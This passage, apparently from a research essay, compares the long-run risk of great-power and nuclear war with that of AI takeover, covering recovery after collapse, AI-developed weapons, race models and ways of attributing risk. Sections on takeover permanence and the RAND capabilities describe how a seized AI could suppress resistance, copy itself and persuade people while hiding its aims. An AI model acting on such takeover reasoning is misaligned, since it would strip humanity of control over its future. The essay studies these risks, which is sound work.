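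Most of the optimism comes from the estimate of 1 in a million, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. If we accept that estimate but allow a 1 in 1,000 chance that the true figure is 1 in 100, the average chance of extinction after a food shortage rises 11-fold, to about 11 in a million. The author agrees that we should be sceptical of models that give such low results, but thinks the history of war makes extinction extremely unlikely anyway.

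Ord's estimate for nuclear war, 1 in 1,000 over a century, is about 1 in 100,000 a year, which is more than a million times higher than the essay's estimate. The two estimates don't cover quite the same outcomes, because Ord also includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. But both he and the essay's author think the risk from AI is much higher than the risk from nuclear war. ÓhÉigeartaigh also thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though he warns that it would leave the world much less able to deal with other threats.

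### What might not come back

Humanity could survive a nuclear war and still lose most of its future. This could happen through permanent technological stagnation or a dystopia that people can't escape, and Rodriguez's estimates leave out both.

Survivors would have books, but they can't replace the skills of people who know how to run a steelworks or make an antibiotic. If those people died before they could train anyone, their successors would have to learn by trial and error. Fuel could also be a problem, because the first industrial countries used coal near the surface, and miners have since removed much of the easiest supply. A society that had to start again might struggle to get enough energy to mine the rest.

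These obstacles might slow recovery by centuries without preventing it. Survivors could salvage refined metal from ruined cities and generate electricity from rivers. Some industrial regions would probably also survive the war. The sceptical essay cites an estimate that the largest first strike any country could have launched in 2010 would have destroyed about 65,000 square kilometres, an area smaller than Portugal and about 3% of the world's urban land. Fire, famine and the loss of electricity would spread the damage much further, but engineers in South America or Australia would still know how to build industrial machinery.

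Political freedom might be harder to recover than technology. The National Academies list curtailed civil liberties among the possible effects of a nuclear war. A government that rationed food during a ten-year famine would have enormous power over its citizens, and might keep that power after the famine ended. The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested that a nuclear war's effect on the values of the civilisation that follows could matter more over the very long run than its chance of causing extinction.

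The worked example's assumption that 1% of nuclear wars cause permanent loss requires only modest pessimism. If one war in ten led to a worldwide collapse and one collapse in ten were permanent, the result would be 1%. If another 2% of wars led to a permanent world dictatorship, the total would be 3%, and war's share of the risk of permanent loss would rise from about 2.4% to about 7%. We have no good evidence for any of these numbers, because modern society has never collapsed worldwide.

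### Would a takeover really be permanent?

After a nuclear war, survivors would struggle with cold, hunger and each other, but the soot causing the cold would not react to their efforts to recover. An AI that had taken control would have a reason to stop people from taking it back, and it would presumably be better at planning than they were. It could watch for resistance and destroy any new computer that might threaten it. It could also copy itself and remain in power indefinitely, whereas human tyrants eventually die, which gives their subjects another chance.

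*Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* applies this contrast to human extinction. Its author guesses that full recovery would be extremely likely even if a nuclear war eventually led to it, presumably because another intelligent species could evolve. A superintelligence that had killed everyone would still be there to prevent that.

The claim that takeovers are permanent is partly true by definition, however. If people regained control after ten years, it would not count as a takeover. It is uncertain how often an AI that seized power could hold on to it. If the worked example's 2% were the chance that AI seizes power, and people reversed half of these seizures, the risk of permanent loss from takeover would be 1%, and war's share would double to almost 5%. Takeover would still be by far the larger risk, but the reversed seizures could kill many people and would belong in a count of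 deaths.

The RAND study suggests why an attempt might fail. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to kill everyone:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that could do it
- the ability to persuade people to help and hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people.

An AI that only wanted power wouldn't need the first, but it would need some version of the others. For example, it couldn't safely kill the people who ran its power stations until machines could replace them, and until then those workers might have some leverage over it. An AI might also control one country while other governments, perhaps with their own AI systems, resisted it.

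These doubts are weaker for a more capable AI. Such a system could wait until robots had made it self-sufficient, and people might build those robots for profit. Vermeer says someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, possibly by accident.

An AI that took over might leave people alive, perhaps because it needed workers or cared a little about human welfare. Such a takeover could kill far fewer people than a nuclear war. It might still be an existential catastrophe, although a less serious one if people flourished under the AI's rule.

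### Building AI after a nuclear war

A nuclear war could also change the chance of a later takeover. Cotton-Barratt, in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to help by stopping humanity from building dangerous AI. He expects that it would come nowhere near killing everyone and that most technological progress would survive it. The remaining powers would be more fearful and hostile, so they would have more reason to rush towards powerful AI and less reason to be careful.

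A reader replied that survivors might instead fear dangerous technology and try hard to avoid another disaster. Cotton-Barratt found this plausible if the catastrophe looked like an accident, but less so for a nuclear war. He thought it somewhat more likely that survivors would create a world government. Their attitude to AI could depend on what part they thought it had played in the war. If they blamed automated warning systems for starting it, they might ban military AI. But if they believed they had lost because the enemy had better AI, they would probably want their own as soon as possible.

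Either way, AI development would probably slow for some time. Taiwan's advanced chip factories rely on a single Dutch company for the machines that print the chips. A large nuclear war could destroy factories, suppliers and power grids in several of the countries the industry depends on. Existing chips would keep working for some years wherever there was electricity, but nobody could build many more without restoring a very long supply chain. A country fighting famine would also need its engineers for more urgent work.

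A delay would reduce the risk of takeover only if people used the time well. The war would kill safety researchers and could end the international talks that might have led to rules. If development resumed 30 years later with the same rivalry and no better understanding of AI, the war would only have postponed most of the danger.

These effects could be as large as the war's direct risk of permanent loss. In the worked example, AI adds 5 percentage points to the chance of war, which adds 0.05 points of direct risk. If a war also halved the chance of a later takeover, from 2% to 1%, this would remove 0.05 points and cancel the war's contribution to the risk of permanent loss, although a billion people would still have died. If the war instead doubled the chance of takeover to 4%, it would add 0.1 points and triple its contribution. Cotton-Barratt's reasons make an increase seem more likely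 than a decrease over the long run, but the evidence is thin.

### What is the future worth?

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that losing all future generations would be far worse than losing even 99% of the people alive now. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* says that this gives the chance of recovery great practical importance. If Parfit is right, a war that kills 5 billion people but allows a full recovery is much closer in badness to no war than to extinction.

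The weight on the future doesn't have to be enormous to change the result. The table extends the worked example with a value for humanity's future, measured in multiples of the lives of everyone alive today. In the table, a takeover destroys all of that value, and a war destroys 1% of it on average.

| Value of the future | War's share of the expected loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 24% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 10 | 5% |
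| 100 | 2.7% |
| Unlimited | 2.4% |

Someone who values the whole future at only ten times as much as the present generation already reaches an answer close to the longtermist one.

People who reject this weighting can argue that killing is wrong because it takes something from a person who wanted to go on living. If someone is never born, there is nobody to suffer a loss. On this view, extinction is terrible because it would kill 8 billion people, and the absence of later generations adds no victims. Recovery doesn't make a war much better either, because if 5 billion people starve, a new civilisation 300 years later does nothing for them.

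They can also object that nobody knows whether the distant future will be good. It might contain more misery than happiness, and any estimate of its value will be a guess. When we multiply a guess about trillions of lives by a guess about a tiny probability, we learn little about the world. The deaths of people alive today are much easier to predict and prevent.

A third objection is that such reasoning could lead people to do harm. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes critics who fear that talk of extinction could justify pre-emptive attacks or authoritarian government, and that it draws attention away from people who are already suffering, particularly marginalised and indigenous peoples. In the case of AI, a government might decide that nuclear war was the lesser evil if it was convinced that people could recover from one but that a rival's superintelligence would end humanity's future. Most of the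 people who starved as a result could be in countries that had no part in the dispute.

Longtermists usually reply that we already care about people who don't exist yet, for instance when we worry about the climate in 2150. Critics can answer that somebody will be alive in 2150 whatever we do, and that harming those people is different from failing to create people. But a nuclear war would change who met whom and when they had children, so almost everyone born a century later would not have existed without it. If only harm to particular people counts, it is hard to explain how the war made those people worse off, even if they lived on a poorer and more dangerous planet.

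Even without extra weight on future generations, takeover causes 76% of the expected deaths in the worked example. War would cause more if it killed more than 3.2 billion people, or if the average takeover killed fewer than 2.5 billion. On Xia and colleagues' figures, a war would have to produce more than 47 million tonnes of soot to kill more than 3.2 billion.

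## Could weapons developed with AI make a war deadlier than nuclear war?

Takeover outweighs war in the worked example partly because even a very large nuclear war would probably leave about a billion people alive. A war fought with weapons not yet invented might leave far fewer. This difference could matter a lot, since in Stephen Clare's 2022 model of great-power war, more than 99% of the existential risk comes through future military technology rather than nuclear weapons.

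The other pathways in the model contribute little, often because they include one very unlikely step or several somewhat unlikely ones. For example, Clare gave a 1% chance that a great-power war would end in worldwide totalitarian rule and a 1% chance that such rule would then be permanent, which gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of both. He thought it about equally unlikely that a war would leave humanity too weak to survive a second disaster.

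### Clare's chain of guesses

Clare estimated the risk from new weapons by multiplying three probabilities. He put the chance that states develop transformative military technology this century above 50%. He gave a 30% to 70% chance that someone would use the technology if it were developed and a great-power war broke out, and a 0.5% to 25% chance that an existential catastrophe would follow if someone used it. He estimated the total risk from great-power war, through all pathways, at 1% to 2% by 2100.

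The last step matters most, because the top of its range is 50 times the bottom. The table sets the first two steps at 60% and 50%, so a war has a 30% chance of involving such weapons. It uses Clare's estimate of a 35% chance of a great-power war by 2100. The final column uses the worked example, in which AI adds 5 percentage points to the chance of war and the chance of takeover is 2%. That column also assumes that the chance of war would be 5% without AI, and that nobody could develop the new weapons without AI.

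| Chance of existential catastrophe if someone uses the weapons | Chance that a war becomes existential because of them | Risk by 2100 | War's share of the risk of permanent loss from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.15% | 0.05% | 3% |
| 5% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 9% |
| 10% | 3% | 1% | 15% |
| 25% | 7.5% | 2.6% | 29% |

Without the new weapons, war's share was about 2.4%. It rises so quickly because the weapons would make every great-power war more dangerous, not only the wars that AI adds. In the 10% row, the added wars contribute 0.2 percentage points of risk, and wars that would have happened anyway contribute 0.15. If other research would have produced the same weapons in time, only the 0.2 points would be due to AI, and war's share would be about 9%.

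War's share of expected deaths is even more sensitive to how deadly the weapons are. If new weapons doubled a war's death toll from 1 billion to 2 billion, that share would rise from 24% to 48%, even if humanity always recovered.

Clare's last range, 0.5% to 25%, has no clear middle. The ordinary average is about 13%, which gives a risk of 1.3% by 2100, while the geometric mean is 3.5%, which gives 0.4%. Some of the danger would remain if the great powers never fought, because armed forces might release a new weapon by accident. Clare gave a 5% to 30% chance that someone would use the new technology even without a war, and that part of the risk isn't due to war.

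Clare warned that he meant the model to capture the gist of his intuitions, and he expected further research to change some of its numbers tenfold. Several academics he spoke to disliked the model, partly because it leaves out feedback, such as a new weapon making two rivals more hostile.

His later profile for 80,000 Hours shows how much the estimate depends on the method. He started from a 0.01% chance that nuclear weapons cause an existential catastrophe in the next century and attributed half of it to major wars. He then assumed that conventional war, biological weapons, AI and unforeseen weapons would each add the same 0.005%. The total is 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000, which he used as the bottom of a range up to 1%. Nuclear weapons make up a fifth of this total, compared with less than 1% in the earlier model. But the equal shares were an assumption, so the lower figure is no better supported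 than the higher one.

### A century of research in ten years

Today's AI is only modest evidence that terrible new weapons are coming. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which drew on workshops with over 300 people, AI mostly makes existing kinds of harm easier and faster to carry out, and is not yet creating entirely new ones.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that this could change quickly once AI matches human researchers. They estimate that research effort would have to grow roughly 600-fold to produce a century of technological progress in a decade. They raise that to about 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, effort grows 10 million-fold, so they think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than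 not unless people agree to slow down.

Between 1925 and the 1980s, the destructive power of the world's explosives increased 10,000-fold. The historian Ian Morris guessed that the West's capacity to make war, which also depends on things like range and logistics, grew about 50-fold over the twentieth century. If a decade brought that much change, governments would have very little time to negotiate treaties and develop habits of restraint.

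The forecast is less convincing for weapons than for technology in general. It relies partly on fast progress in subjects such as mathematics making up for slow progress elsewhere, but weapons have to be built and tested, and progress in mathematics can't replace that. Clare also pointed out that the twentieth century may have been an anomaly, and that to repeat its advances in weaponry, states would need something at least ten times as destructive as a thermonuclear warhead.

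AI could also make war deadlier without any new kind of weapon. If robots built factories that built more robots, a country could produce far more nuclear warheads. Forethought thinks that today's arsenals are unlikely to cause a catastrophic nuclear winter but that arsenals many times larger would be much more likely to. Ten times today's total would be about 125,000 warheads, less than twice the Cold War peak. Extra warheads would eventually make little difference because few cities would be left to burn.

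### Engineered pathogens

A disease is the most likely of these weapons to kill more people than a nuclear war. The Black Death killed between a third and half of all Europeans, and Forethought warns that an engineered pathogen could spread faster, resist treatment and kill nearly everyone it infected. Without very good preparation, a single release could kill most people on Earth. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that biological agents, unlike other weapons of mass destruction, can copy themselves, so even a small release could become a worldwide disaster.

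This also makes such a disease a poor weapon for a state. Travellers would soon carry it back to the country that released it. In 1942, Japanese biological attacks in China reportedly made thousands of Japan's own soldiers ill. A government could hardly vaccinate hundreds of millions of its citizens in secret, and the disease might evolve until the vaccine no longer worked.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then kept developing biological weapons for decades. It never used them in combat, but 80,000 Hours notes that accidental releases from research facilities killed dozens of people. Great-power rivalry may therefore be more likely to cause an engineered pandemic through an accident during an arms race than through a deliberate attack in a war.

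A government might also want biological weapons that it would be mad to use, because they could deter enemies much more cheaply than nuclear weapons do. But nobody believes a government's threat to release a disease that would kill its own people, unless it seems reckless enough to do it. Automation might make the threat believable, as it can with nuclear threats. Forethought suggests that AI could let countries commit irrevocably to using weapons of mass destruction in response to an attack, even if their retaliation also hurt them. A leader who never wanted to release a pathogen could then still have a reason to build one and let a machine control its release, which a false alarm could be enough to trigger.

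AI would help defenders too, for instance by designing vaccines faster. Stockpiles of protective equipment, ultraviolet lights that disinfect indoor air, and systems that detect outbreaks early would work even against diseases that nobody has thought of. But AI can speed up vaccine design much more than it can speed up filling warehouses with masks or fitting lamps in millions of buildings. The Federation of American Scientists worries that attacks could outpace detection and response, but says that laboratory skills and access to materials are still significant barriers to making biological weapons. Those barriers protect us from terrorists better than from great powers, which already have laboratories and experts.

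### Mass-produced autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person directing each strike. Unlike a pathogen, they don't infect people, so a state could use them with much less danger to its own population. This makes them more tempting to use, but less likely to kill everyone by accident.

Weapons developed with AI have so far killed far fewer people than a nuclear war would. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study involving 272 experts, includes a rough estimate that AI-enhanced drones have caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. The smallest nuclear war that Xia and colleagues modelled would kill 27 million people directly. The top of the drone estimate is less than 1% of that number, and it includes the wounded as well as the dead.

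Engineers can already build flying drones the size of a bumblebee, and Forethought calculates that one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar. Delivering the drones would be harder than storing them, because they would have to reach 8 billion people on tiny batteries, with many of those people indoors and most of them thousands of kilometres away. Drones don't multiply as a disease does, so an attacker would have to build and deliver at least one for every victim.

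A government would have to set out to commit mass murder on an enormous scale to kill more people with drones than a nuclear war would. Some governments have wanted to murder whole populations, so we can't dismiss this possibility. But a government that only wanted to win would aim at soldiers, weapons and leaders. Precise weapons might make some wars less deadly, because an army that can find one commander has less reason to destroy a whole district.

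Kempkey and colleagues describe the AI-coordinated drone swarms now maturing in Ukraine as the most concrete way smaller conflicts could become more destructive, because the technology could spread along with the experience of using it. Building and operating a swarm currently costs much less than protecting people from one, but defenders may catch up, since interceptor drones would also get cheaper.

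Autonomous weapons could do permanent harm without killing very many people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the belief that advanced AI would let one country destroy a rival's military power without significant casualties of its own. If the winner were a dictator with a loyal robot army, there might be no soldiers left who could refuse orders or overthrow him. Clare's figure of 1 in 10,000 for permanent totalitarian rule would then look too low. If AI raised the two 1% chances he multiplied to get it to 10% each, 1 war in 100 would lead to such rule, which is as much permanent loss as the worked example assumes from nuclear war.

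### Weapons nobody has thought of

Forethought gives the example of atomically precise manufacturing, which would build objects from individual molecules and could produce new weapons. It might also produce medicines, computer chips and cheaper versions of existing weapons. The most worrying possibility is a tiny machine that copies itself and has no natural predators. Living cells show that molecular machines can copy themselves, but they evolved over billions of years, and nobody knows how hard it would be to design an alternative.

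We can't say whether a weapon that nobody has imagined would harm its user or could be defended against. The past century produced perhaps two kinds of weapon that could plausibly kill a large part of humanity, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. If AI compressed another century of research into a decade, that decade might produce a similar number. Two examples are very weak evidence for a forecast, but they make Clare's figure of more than 50% for new military technology look reasonable.

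Historical evidence is mixed on whether states would use a new weapon. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three weeks after its first nuclear test, when no other country could retaliate in kind. Yet Britain, Germany and the United States held large stocks of poison gas during World War II and never used it against each other in battle, partly because they feared retaliation. A new weapon therefore seems most dangerous while only one side has it. A burst of AI research could create several such periods in quick succession.

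### How far could a war escalate?

Past wars also provide some evidence about how large future wars could get. Researchers often find that battle deaths fit a power law, in which the probability of a war with *x* deaths is proportional to

*x*^(−*α*)

The smaller *α* is, the more common enormous wars are. Clare and a co-author reviewed six papers and a book, and found estimates of *α* from 1.35 to 1.74, with an average of 1.6.

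If war sizes follow a power law, a war that reaches a given size has a 1/*k*^(*α*−1) chance of growing to at least *k* times that size. World War II killed almost 17 million soldiers, and a war that killed all 8 billion people would be about 480 times as large. With *α* at 1.6, about 1 in 40 wars at least as large as World War II would kill everyone. The share is about 1 in 9 with *α* at 1.35 and about 1 in 100 with *α* at 1.74.

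The estimate that one world war in nine would kill every human being is hard to believe. The formula puts no upper limit on deaths, and with *α* below 2 it implies that the average war kills an infinite number of people. A real war can't kill more people than are alive, so the curve must bend down somewhere, but the data don't show where.

War sizes may not follow a power law. Only two of the studies tested other curves, and both found alternatives that fit about as well, including the lognormal distribution, which makes extreme wars rarer. Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky found that the largest wars are less common than a power law predicts. They suggested that public pressure for peace grows as a war draws in more people, and that huge wars become too complicated to manage. Clare and his co-author weren't fully convinced by either explanation. They thought technology might have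 limited how far wars could escalate in the nineteenth century, but saw no strong reason to think it still does.

Arden Koehler, one of Ord's interviewers, objected that a war would be unlikely to continue once 90% of the population was dead. Clare partly accepts this in his profile for 80,000 Hours, saying that leaders would have a huge incentive to stop before they had killed everyone. But governments can fight on for a very long time. Paraguay may have lost a quarter of its people or more in its war with Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay from 1864 to 1870, and it kept fighting until Brazilian troops killed its president. Still, most Paraguayans were probably alive when the war ended.

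This is more reassuring for missiles and drones, which a ceasefire can stop, than for an epidemic, which it can't. Leaders might also release a weapon without knowing how much harm it would do. Clare thinks an army that is about to lose may take risks with untested weapons, and that their effects in battle may differ from those in tests. The lower part of his 0.5% to 25% range therefore seems right for weapons that people can stop using, and the upper part seems plausible only for something that spreads by itself.

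Koehler later explained that she had been asking how much risk war adds once AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons are counted separately. Counted that way, war adds little, because a pathogen released in a war counts under pandemics and a robot army under AI. Clare replied that the risks are hard to separate, because better relations between the United States and China would reduce the danger from both ordinary weapons and these new ones.

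## How should a takeover hastened by war or rivalry be counted?

Anyone adding up the risks from AI has to decide whether a takeover hastened by rivalry belongs under misalignment, under great-power conflict, or partly under both. For example, the United States might fear that China is about to overtake it, skip three months of testing, and put an AI system in charge of its military networks. If the system then seized power, no war would have been fought, but the takeover might not have happened without the rivalry.

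### How rivalry could make a takeover more likely

Developers can build AGI faster and more easily if they ignore safety, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. A race would therefore leave less time for research on controlling AI and draw money and people away from it. Governments would also become more secretive, making it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety and for the public to debate the risks. The danger might depend most on the least careful developer, and a 2020 survey found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, including several whose developers dismissed safety concerns.

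Fear of losing could lead officials to accept risks they would normally reject. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, quoted in the same article, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind a rival.

A war would probably increase this pressure, because a government that expected to lose within weeks would have little reason to wait for test results. No great powers have fought each other while building AGI, so we only have evidence from other technologies. In 1944 the United States sent its B-29 bomber into combat although the engines still tended to overheat and catch fire, a fault that had destroyed a prototype the year before. The Manhattan Project is more reassuring, because its physicists checked whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. One of them, Arthur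 Compton, later said that it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. But the physicists could calculate that the fire wouldn't spread, and AI developers have no comparable calculation.

It is also unclear how much the great powers are racing now. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds no obvious public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and notes that the American government has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls. Some of the danger may therefore come from a race that hasn't properly started.

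### Why rivals might race when they know the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of how competition erodes safety. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

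The teams also differ from one race to another in their enmity, *e*. At 0, a team doesn't care who builds the AI. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. If there are *n* teams and none of them knows anybody's skill, including its own, then

chance of disaster = 1 − *µ* / (*en*)

or zero if *µ* is at least as large as *en*. With two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) and *µ* = 1, the chance is 50%. To see why they stop there, suppose one team cuts its safety by another percentage point. Its chance of winning rises by one point, but the prize is only worth half as much as a sure success, because the AI fails half the time. So the team gains half a point. It also loses half a point, because it would have won half the time anyway and its AI is now slightly more dangerous.

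| Teams | Enmity | What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Nobody's skill | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | Nobody's skill | 80% |
| 5 | 0.5 | Nobody's skill | 60% |
| 2 | 0.5 | Nobody's skill | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | Its own skill | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | Everyone's skill | 67% |

More rivals and more enmity between them make disaster more likely. More surprisingly, so does knowing how capable the teams are. A team that knows it is weak takes bigger risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind also takes bigger risks.

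In this model, all of the danger comes from rivalry, because teams that don't care who wins choose complete safety, and complete safety always works. But real developers might lose control of an AI even if they took every precaution they could think of. The teams in the model also can't attack each other, so it can't produce a war.

RAND researchers modelled the choice facing two governments. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that each country picks either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first country to reach AGI gets a benefit *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance *x* of getting there first, and otherwise the odds are even. If either country accelerates, both pay a shared cost *c*. Accelerating against a cautious rival is worthwhile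 if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

With made-up values of 100 for *A*, 20 for *B* and 25% for *x*, the left side is 20. The table shows what a country can expect to get if the shared cost is below or above 20.

| Shared cost | Both cautious | It accelerates alone | Only its rival accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| 30 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 30 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries accelerate and end up with 50 when they could have had 60. In the second row, a country that trusts its rival to be cautious will be cautious too. But if it expects its rival to accelerate, it still does better by accelerating, since it will suffer the shared loss anyway.

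Abraham and colleagues combine AI that escapes control, weapons that people build with AI's help, and instability between great powers into one shared harm. This makes sense for predicting whether countries will race, but it doesn't show how much of the harm is war. They also assume that two reckless countries create no more danger than one. If a second racer added to the danger, a country would have more reason to be cautious, even after its rival had accelerated.

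Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic, because he starts with the race already under way. A country can deploy its AGI now or let its rival go first. Deploying costs *I*, and the AGI has a probability *π* of being safe. If it is safe, whoever deployed it wins a prize *V* and the other country gets nothing. If not, both countries suffer ruin, which costs each of them *D*. So the country that goes first can expect

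*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

and the other can expect −(1 − *π*)*D*. The term for ruin is the same in both, so it has no effect on which position is better.

Suppose the AGI is 80% likely to be safe, deploying it costs 10, the prize is 50 and ruin costs 200. The country that deploys first expects to lose 10, and the other expects to lose 40. Going first is therefore the better choice, although both would be better off if neither deployed. With these numbers, countries race at an expected loss whenever the prize is between 12.5 and 62.5, a range Tan calls the "suicide region". If ruin costs 1,000, the bottom of the range stays at 12.5 and the top rises to 262.5, so a worse disaster doesn't deter countries from racing and makes racing an expected loss for more prizes.

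If each country thinks its own AI is safer, the risk of ruin does matter, but it encourages racing. Suppose a country considers its own AGI 80% safe and its rival's 70% safe. That 10-point difference adds 20 (a tenth of 200) to the benefit it sees in going first. The people most worried about a disaster could therefore be the most eager to win the race.

All of this assumes that the rival deploys immediately if the first country holds back. If restraint by one side gave both more time for safety research, ruin would become less likely, and the harm it would do would count in favour of waiting. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a similar case, in which two companies can slow down while safety research catches up with their AI. A higher risk of disaster makes them more likely to slow down. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and slowing down can both be stable, so the outcome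 depends on what each company expects the other to do.

Tan also finds that sharing the prize would help, much as Fearon's "compensation" would. In the example, if the loser were guaranteed about 44% of the prize, neither country would deploy until the prize reached 112.5, the point at which deploying benefits the two countries combined.

The models differ on whether openness makes a race safer. Abraham and colleagues think cooperation requires ways to verify that a rival isn't accelerating. Tan agrees that monitoring would calm a race while both countries were far from AGI, but warns that a country might rush out an unsafe system if it saw that its rival was about to finish. Armstrong and colleagues likewise find that knowing everyone's skill can be dangerous. Information would reassure a country if it proved that a rival was keeping to a limit, but not if it showed that the rival was three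 weeks ahead.

### One race, two dangers

In these models, a country can only race or hold back, but real governments could also attack. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) take two assumptions from people who want the United States to race: superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and governments know this. They don't defend these assumptions, but argue that the two together make a race extremely dangerous.

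The assumptions that could drive China to attack an American project would, if true, also make a loss of control more likely. To give one country a decisive advantage, AI would have to improve so quickly that nobody else could catch up, which would leave researchers very little time to learn to control it. Losing control of an AI that could defeat every army would also be about as bad as a loss of control could get.

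Katzke and Futerman describe three ways a country might race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race. It might keep the project secret, which would be hard because rivals could monitor its energy use, buildings and staff. Or its rivals might hold back because they thought they could still win. This last case requires a close race, in which neither side can spare time for safety.

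The risks of war and takeover can therefore move in opposite directions. Spies who steal American research help China keep up, which gives it less reason to attack but leaves the United States without a lead it could use to proceed more cautiously. Better security would do the reverse. A policy that lowered the chance of war by 2 percentage points and raised the chance of takeover by 2 would look like a success to someone who counted only wars, but in the worked example it would prevent 20 million expected deaths and cause 160 million.

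Removing the race would reduce both dangers. Katzke and Futerman think this is possible because they don't see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a description that *Against racing to AGI* also rejects. In their illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and neither wants to race if it trusts the other not to. If superintelligence would give only a modest advantage, their argument is weaker, but so is the case for racing.

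### Why the shares can add up to 167%

The worked example gave takeover a 2% chance and ignored any effect of rivalry. Suppose the chance is 2% without rivalry and 6% with rivalry, and would be zero if researchers solved misalignment.

A cause's attributable share is the fraction of the risk that would disappear without it. Solving misalignment would remove all 6 percentage points, so misalignment's share is 100%. Ending the rivalry would remove 4 of the 6 points, so rivalry's share is 67%. The two shares add up to 167%.

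The shares of takeovers attributed to misalignment and to rivalry can correctly add up to more than 100%, because some takeovers need both causes. Suppose a takeover happens in six of 100 worlds like ours. In two of the six, misalignment would have been enough by itself. The other four takeovers needed both misalignment and rivalry, so removing either would have prevented them. Misalignment's share is therefore all six takeovers and rivalry's is four, which add up to ten because four takeovers are counted twice.

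Epidemiologists have long dealt with the same problem. Children with the inherited disease phenylketonuria suffer brain damage if they eat ordinary amounts of protein, because their bodies can't break down one of its components. A strict diet from birth can prevent the damage, and so would a working gene, so genes and diet are each responsible for 100% of it.

Smoking and asbestos can both cause lung cancer, though neither is strictly necessary for it. In 1979, Cuyler Hammond, Irving Selikoff and Herbert Seidman compared American insulation workers, who had breathed in asbestos, with other men. Each year, lung cancer killed about 11 in 100,000 men exposed to neither, 58 exposed only to asbestos, 123 who only smoked and 602 exposed to both. Among men exposed to both, avoiding cigarettes would have prevented about 90% of the deaths and avoiding asbestos about 80%, so the two shares add up to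 170%.

Attributable shares can also add up to less than 100% when either of two causes would be enough to bring about a catastrophe. For example, companies compete to build AI, just as countries do. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies during the period when AI goes from automating the engineering of AI systems to surpassing human scientists in every field. If the companies compete, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule on the pace of research would extend it to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. These numbers come from an illustrative scenario and aren't forecasts, but they show that commercial competition could be very dangerous even if the United States and China were on excellent terms.

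If commercial competition alone would raise the risk of takeover to 6%, ending great-power rivalry would not reduce it. Ending commercial competition might not reduce it either, because governments would still race. Each would then have an attributable share of zero, even though ending both would reduce the risk by 4 percentage points. A treaty between governments would also have to slow down companies to get the full benefit.

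### Three ways to keep the accounts

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, produces shares that add up to the total. The method removes the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the reduction from removing each one. Removing misalignment first eliminates all 6 points and leaves nothing for rivalry. Removing rivalry first eliminates 4 points, and removing misalignment then eliminates the other 2. The averages are 4 points for misalignment and 2 for rivalry, so the two causes split equally the 4 points that needed both.

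Gan uses the same averaging to ask why companies race. They compete for the commercial prize, and each considers only its own share of the danger it creates. Removing the competition before the other cause closes over 90% of the gap between the risk from racing and the risk under a common rule. Averaged over both orders, the competition explains only 65% of the gap, so removing it second must close less than 40%. The share of the risk attributed to competition therefore depends heavily on whether the other cause has already been removed.

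The worked example also includes 0.05 points of permanent loss caused directly by AI-triggered wars. The table assumes that these wars would not happen without rivalry.

| Way of counting | Misalignment | Rivalry, including war | Sum | Rivalry as a share of the 6.05 points of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By final event | 6 points | 0.05 points | 6.05 points | 0.8% |
| By removable cause | 6 points | 4.05 points | 10.05 points | 67% |
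| By Shapley value | 4 points | 2.05 points | 6.05 points | 34% |

Counting each disaster by its final event suits a forecaster who has to put it in exactly one category, or someone planning a shelter who needs to know whether to expect fallout or hostile machines. But this method makes rivalry look almost harmless, because it ignores everything that happened before the takeover.

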